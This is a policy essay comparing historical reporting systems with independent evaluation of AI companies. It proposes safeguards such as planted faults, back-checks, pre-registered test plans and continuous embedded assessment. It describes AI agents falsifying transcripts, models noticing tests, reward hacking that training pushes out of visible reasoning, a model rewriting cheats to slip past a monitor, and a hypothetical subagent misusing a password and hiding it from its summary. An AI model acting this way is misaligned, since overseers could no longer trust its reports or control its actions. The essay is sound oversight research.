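Stopping one government from controlling every AI evaluator would prevent only some reporting failures. A lenient auditor, a frightened statistician and a company that ignores a good report each require a different remedy. The earlier cases help match remedies to failures, especially where someone changed a reporting system and researchers measured the results.

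### The cases side by side

| Reporting body | Who paid it | Who could check it | Who saw its reports | What happened to bearers of bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assyrian scholars | The king | Scholars in other cities | The king and his court | Many sent terrible omens without any known punishment |
| Roman magistrates | Nobody | Nobody, if they reported lightning at night | The presiding magistrate and the voters | Caesar's supporters threw Bibulus off the platform |
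| Han officials | The emperor | Anyone, for eclipses | The court | Emperor Wu almost executed Dong Zhongshu |
| Song observatories | The emperor | Each other, but they colluded | The palace | The staff blocked the reforms of Shen, who exposed them |
| Gujarat's auditors | The factories, or a central pool in the trial | Engineering colleges that repeated the measurements | The factory and the regulator | Under the old system, a strict auditor could lose business |
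| Statistical offices | The government | Economists, satellites, Eurostat | Everyone | Governments removed, prosecuted or dismissed them |
| METR at Anthropic | Not Anthropic, apart from free tokens | Nobody outside, for the redacted evidence | Anthropic in full, the public in part | No known punishment, but Anthropic could end its access |

Who paid the observers mattered less than one might expect. Scholars paid by the king of Assyria still warned him that his land would revolt. China's central government paid the firms that ran its air monitors, but the firms still seem to have become lenient towards cities that gave them other work. In a trial in Gujarat, audits improved greatly when a central pool paid for them, but the trial made other changes at the same time.

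The possibility of checking a report reduced distortion more consistently. Pankenier found no solar eclipses in the Han records that were provably invented for political reasons, whereas signs in favour of Wang Mang multiplied after he rewarded the first forger. Autocracies seem to exaggerate government spending more than trade, which their trading partners also record. Argentina is the main exception, because outsiders soon exposed its false inflation figures but could not make the government stop publishing them.

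Even an obvious falsehood can survive if people are afraid to contradict it. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) retells a story from the Qin dynasty, which came just before the Han. The chancellor Zhao Gao wanted to revolt and needed to know which officials would obey him. He presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Some stayed silent, some said a horse and some said a deer. Zhao Gao later prosecuted those who had said a deer, and the rest were terrified of him from then on.

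Every official present could look at the animal and check Zhao Gao's claim that it was a horse. He wanted to find out who would tell the truth when doing so was dangerous, and then to make it more dangerous. As Niu argues, he was not trying to deceive anyone about the deer. Other statisticians could similarly learn from Georgiou's trials that telling the truth is dangerous.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

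Eclipses did not cause the disasters they were supposed to announce, so if a scholar hid one, the king lost only the chance to perform a ritual. The ancient cases can therefore show how people distort reports, but not how much damage the distortion does. A hidden fault in an AI system can do harm even if nobody believes it exists. The factories of Gujarat are a closer match to AI evaluation, because people breathe the smoke whatever the auditor reports.

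Real harm can also expose false reassurance. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, give an example from OpenAI. The company reported that its monitoring left out less than 0.1% of its internal agents' traffic. But the monitors that read the agents' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests during which agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The hack revealed this gap, whereas nothing could have shown an Assyrian king that his scholars were wrong about Jupiter. For the worst AI risks, however, such a correction would come too late.

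An AI company holds the evidence about its own systems, whereas anyone in the right place could watch an eclipse. Outsiders also can't calculate what the company's logs should contain, the way astronomers can calculate what ancient skies looked like. Even the company may lack a full record. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands and outputs differ from the real ones.

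An AI model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas Mars follows the same course whether or not anyone watches it. OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about tests and oversight "metagaming". Charnock and colleagues report that the rate at which OpenAI's model o3 openly reasoned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during training. OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay visible in a model's written reasoning. If the rate fell back to 2%, the model might have stopped noticing tests or only stopped writing about them.

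### How training can hide the evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors read it for signs of misbehaviour. METR found that access to this reasoning raised the share of misbehaviour that monitors caught from 52% to 80% on average. However, a company can spoil this evidence by accident.

In one Google training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open mention of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents this run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

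*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, so anyone who counted only the mentions would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number of silent shortcuts among them would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46.

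In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, although one small run can't show how large the effect would be in other models. Anthropic has reported a mistake similar to Google's, in which a technical error made rewards depend partly on a model's written reasoning in 8% of its training episodes.

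This kind of penalty affects the report without fixing the problem, just as firing a statistician doesn't reduce unemployment. Evaluators who rely on a model's reasoning therefore need to know how the company trained the model.

### Eight features

| Feature | Failure it targets | Best evidence from the cases | Cost | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment and pay outside the overseen actor's control | Capture, slanted readings | Gujarat's trial cut false passes by about 80%, as part of a package | Fees, and time for evaluators to learn each company's systems | Offer evaluators other contracts or jobs, as Chinese cities did |
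| Several observers kept apart | Suppression, collusion | Assyrian rivals exposed a false sighting of Venus, while the Song observatories colluded | Twice the staff and access | Copy the other observer, or use the same flawed test |
| Test plans recorded in advance | Dropping or changing a test after seeing the results | Verbiest announced the length of a shadow before officials measured it | Less freedom to follow up surprises | Plan only easy tests |
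| Fixed reporting dates | Timing, unnoticed gaps | US job losses came out hours before a vote on the bureau's new head | Rushed or outdated reports | Put off an awkward test until after the date |
| Back-checks and planted test cases | Suppression, invention, careless work | Colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings in Gujarat | A second measurement | Learn to recognise the checks |
| Publication by default, with narrow redaction and a statement of what was lost | Suppression after delivery | METR listed the important gaps in its November report, but readers still could not check the evidence | Leaks, less candid staff | Call bad news a trade secret |
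| Job and legal protection | Fear | Georgiou's 15 years in legal trouble, and McEntarfer's dismissal during a fixed term, show what weak protection allows | Careless reporters get protection too | Cut the budget, or prosecute over procedure |
| A duty to answer in public and to escalate | Failure to heed | Emperors often answered eclipses in public, but the answer could be a general amnesty | Management time, legal risk | Make a promise that nobody checks |

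The evidence for recording test plans in advance is thin, but the practice should prevent anyone from dropping an awkward test unnoticed. Evaluators write down their tests, and the results that would count as serious, before they see any data. When Anthropic dropped METR's check on computing power midway, the public found out because METR chose to mention it. With a published plan, readers would have noticed anyway. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should be able to define their own measures, not just validate the company's choices. Otherwise, a company could fill the plan with tests it expects to pass.

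A planted test case is a fault that someone inserts to see whether an evaluator or monitor reports it. Suppose an evaluator hides half of the faults it finds. If it receives ten planted faults that it can easily find but can't tell from real ones, the chance that it reports all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or less than one in a thousand.

Anthropic used known cheats in this way to test the software that monitors its training runs, and the software reliably detected about 90% of them. In a harder test, a model that could see the monitor's reasoning repeatedly rewrote the detected cheats. About 40% of these cheats then fell below the severity threshold. Anthropic considers the harder test unrealistic, but a company that quotes the 90% figure should also explain that it applies to cheats that were already known.

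### Concrete options for embedded assessment

Charnock and most of the co-authors work at GovAI. They set out seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle before an embedded assessment, and give several options for each.

| Question | Options | What they recommend now |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | The monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can do, the alignment of models | At least these three areas |
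| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, or continuously | Continuously |
| When does it take place? | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
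| What terms govern it? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreement on all four in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior safety employee, the board or a similar body, or a government | A senior employee first, then the board |

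A company that can decide when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the company time to prepare, as it did for the factories in Gujarat. Inspectors of food and drug factories often arrive unannounced, but this would be harder to arrange at an AI company, because evaluators need vetting and equipment, and the company might have to pause a large training run.

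Continuous assessment avoids most of these problems. A company can temporarily improve its practices for a week-long assessment, but to keep that up all year it would have to be well run. Evaluators who are already there can also start work quickly after an incident. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI and the evaluators had planned two days on site but needed six, and the AI tools used to help analyse the material cost about $400,000.

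Shorter assessments also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding list the assumptions it depends on and expire automatically once those assumptions no longer hold. For example, if a company gave its agents access to new tools, an earlier finding that the agents could do little damage would expire.

Charnock and colleagues suggest a legal safe harbour, in which the company promises not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed limits. This would not protect evaluators from a prosecutor, and Georgiou needed that protection.

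All of these options depend on companies agreeing to them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a company that volunteers may face legal and reputational risks that a more secretive rival avoids. A company with something to hide has even more reason to refuse. A voluntary agreement can't remove the volunteer's disadvantage, but a law requiring every large developer to host evaluators would.

### Independence against access and expertise

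Evaluators with no ties to an AI company may not know where to look. During its three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting made the company's software mislabel its agents' activity, so the monitors became much less likely to examine that activity. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

Evaluators gain this kind of knowledge by spending time inside a company, but they also make friends there. Regulators of other industries accept some of this risk. The United States keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods for AI evaluators. They also suggest rotating evaluators, although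 newcomers would have to learn the company's systems from the start.

Gradual rotation would preserve more of this knowledge. If a company hosts six evaluators and replaces two every six months, each stays for 18 months, and four of the six always have at least six months' experience. For five companies, this would take 20 new evaluators a year, which may be more than the field can supply.

Where there are too few evaluators to rotate, Charnock and colleagues suggest that members of the evaluator's organisation who work outside the company review the findings. This would help if an evaluator had become too friendly with the company's staff. It would help less if the whole organisation was afraid of losing its access, because the reviewers would share that fear. A second organisation would be a better check, especially if a pooled fund had assigned it.

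For now, poor access seems the greater problem, since even an independent evaluator can't assess a system it has not seen. But access and independence conflict less than companies may suggest, because a company can open its systems to evaluators without choosing them, paying them or approving what they write.

### Publication against candour and security

Staff may speak less openly to evaluators if a public report could quote them. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees might censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to places where evaluators can't follow. An AI company could also fear that a court would order it to produce any document it gives to evaluators, as a US court ordered the bank Capital One to produce a security consultant's report on a data breach.

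The Assyrian letters are some evidence that privacy helps candour, since the scholars wrote things to the king that he would never have put in a public inscription. But when an organisation deals with its failures privately, nobody else can learn from them. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where governments were more capable and more digital. Niu suggests such governments may resolve failures internally before the public hears of them. They may also have fewer failures, and counts of public incidents can't distinguish between the two explanations.

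Evaluators can often protect staff by publishing a finding without naming the people who helped them reach it. Protecting trade secrets is harder. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed letting companies redact information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to third parties, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. These exceptions may still allow extensive redaction, since Anthropic gave commercial reasons, among others, for its heavy redactions in METR's November report.

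Redaction is less harmful if the report includes a statement of what was removed. Companies could also agree to release the redacted commercial details after, say, a year, when many of their trade secrets would be worth much less.

Charnock and colleagues also consider an exit clause, which would let a company block publication of the findings as long as the public learned that an assessment had taken place. Suppose that 30 of every 100 assessments are unfavourable, and that companies block all of these and a tenth of the others. Of the 37 blocked reports, 30 (81%) would be unfavourable, so readers could reasonably infer that a blocked report was probably bad news, though they wouldn't know what was wrong. The clause would still be better than the silent withdrawal that METR offered companies in its spring pilot, which could hide both the problem and any sign that one was likely. Charnock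 and colleagues recognise that an exit clause could attract more companies, but conclude that companies should not be able to block findings.

### Binding thresholds against invention

If a bad test result automatically stopped an AI model's release, a rival company, a hostile government or an attention-seeking evaluator might be tempted to invent a bad result, as Roman politicians were tempted to invent reports of lightning. The developer would also have a stronger reason to keep a real bad result out of the record.

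Requiring confirmation would make inventing reports less attractive. In the earlier example from Rome, blocking a law was worth 100 to the person who invented a sign, and the expected loss from inventing it was 20. Suppose instead that a report causes only a short delay, worth 10, while a second team repeats the test. If the second team wrongly confirms one invented fault in 20, the expected gain is 10 + (0.05 × 100) = 15, which is less than the expected loss. This works only for faults that a second team can test quickly and fairly reliably. If it wrongly confirmed one in five, the expected gain would be 30, which is more than the expected loss.

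A law could also leave the release decision to the company but require it to publish a response to the evaluators' report. A false alarm would then do little damage, and evaluators would have less reason to soften a real warning for fear of stopping a release. But a company in a hurry could publish an excuse and go ahead with the release.

OpenAI recently showed that a company can act on a bad result even when no rule forces it to. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns in testing. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

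OpenAI clearly heeded its test results here, because it had planned to launch the model in October and gave up the launch over them. But it also had commercial reasons to be careful. The Hugging Face attack had temporarily slowed its model development and caused, in its own words, "great cost and delays to frontier research", and few customers would want a model that lies to them about its work. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how a company would respond to a fault that endangered other people but did not put off customers.

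Zeff describes the cancellation as rare. If a company overruled its testers and released a model anyway, the public might never find out. Even in this case, Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after the Journal had reported it. If companies had to publish such decisions, the public could count how often they heed their testers.

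### One finding, from the logs to a decision

Suppose an AI company uses thousands of agents to write its code. One agent passes part of its task to a subagent. The subagent finds a password that gives it more computing power, uses it to start a job that nobody approved, and leaves this out of its summary.

The company's logs have to record what happened, so evaluators test them by planting harmless misbehaviour in the system, including among the subagents. In one real case, METR discovered that Anthropic's monitors were missing all subagent activity, and Anthropic fixed the bug within 24 hours. Agents can also falsify their own transcripts, so the evaluators compare these with separate records of who used the company's computers. This back-check reveals the unapproved job.

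The evaluators then have to decide how serious the problem is. The plan they recorded before the assessment set a limit of one unauthorised use of a password per 1,000 runs. They examine 5,000 runs and find nine cases, or 1.8 per 1,000. The company replies that this could be bad luck, which is plausible because the 95% confidence interval, about 0.8 to 3.4, includes the limit.

A pooled fund assigns a second team, which examines another 5,000 runs without seeing the first result and finds 11 cases. Together, the teams have found 20 cases in 10,000 runs, or 2 per 1,000, with an interval from about 1.2 to 3.1. The whole interval is now above the limit, so the company can no longer blame chance. Because the evaluators set the limit in advance, the company also can't accuse them of choosing one to make it look bad.

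The evaluators send their report to the company's head of safety, who is accountable for the response. They also send it directly to the board, because anyone who controls how a report is delivered can control what arrives. Niu gives an example from the Tang dynasty, whose later emperors used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military orders. Over time, the eunuchs gained the power to decide which documents reached the emperor first.

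The agreement sets the date of the public report. Before that date, the company asks the evaluators to remove the name of the computer system, the way the subagent found the password, and the rate of 2 per 1,000. They remove the name and the method, which could help an attacker, but keep the rate. The report states what they removed and that their conclusion does not depend on it. A safe harbour in the contract prevents the company from suing them for publishing the rate.

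The company now has 30 days to publish an answer. It announces that each agent will get a password that works only for its own task, and that its next model will not run inside the company until the fix passes a new test. The board approves the delay and records its reasons. If the board had refused to act and the danger had been serious enough, the agreement would have let the evaluators take their full findings to a government body.

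Finally, the evaluators check the fix by examining another 10,000 runs. They would expect about 20 cases at the old rate, so finding none would be strong evidence that the fix works. They check the records of computer use as well as the agents' written reasoning, because the company's training might have stopped the agents from mentioning the passwords but not from using them.
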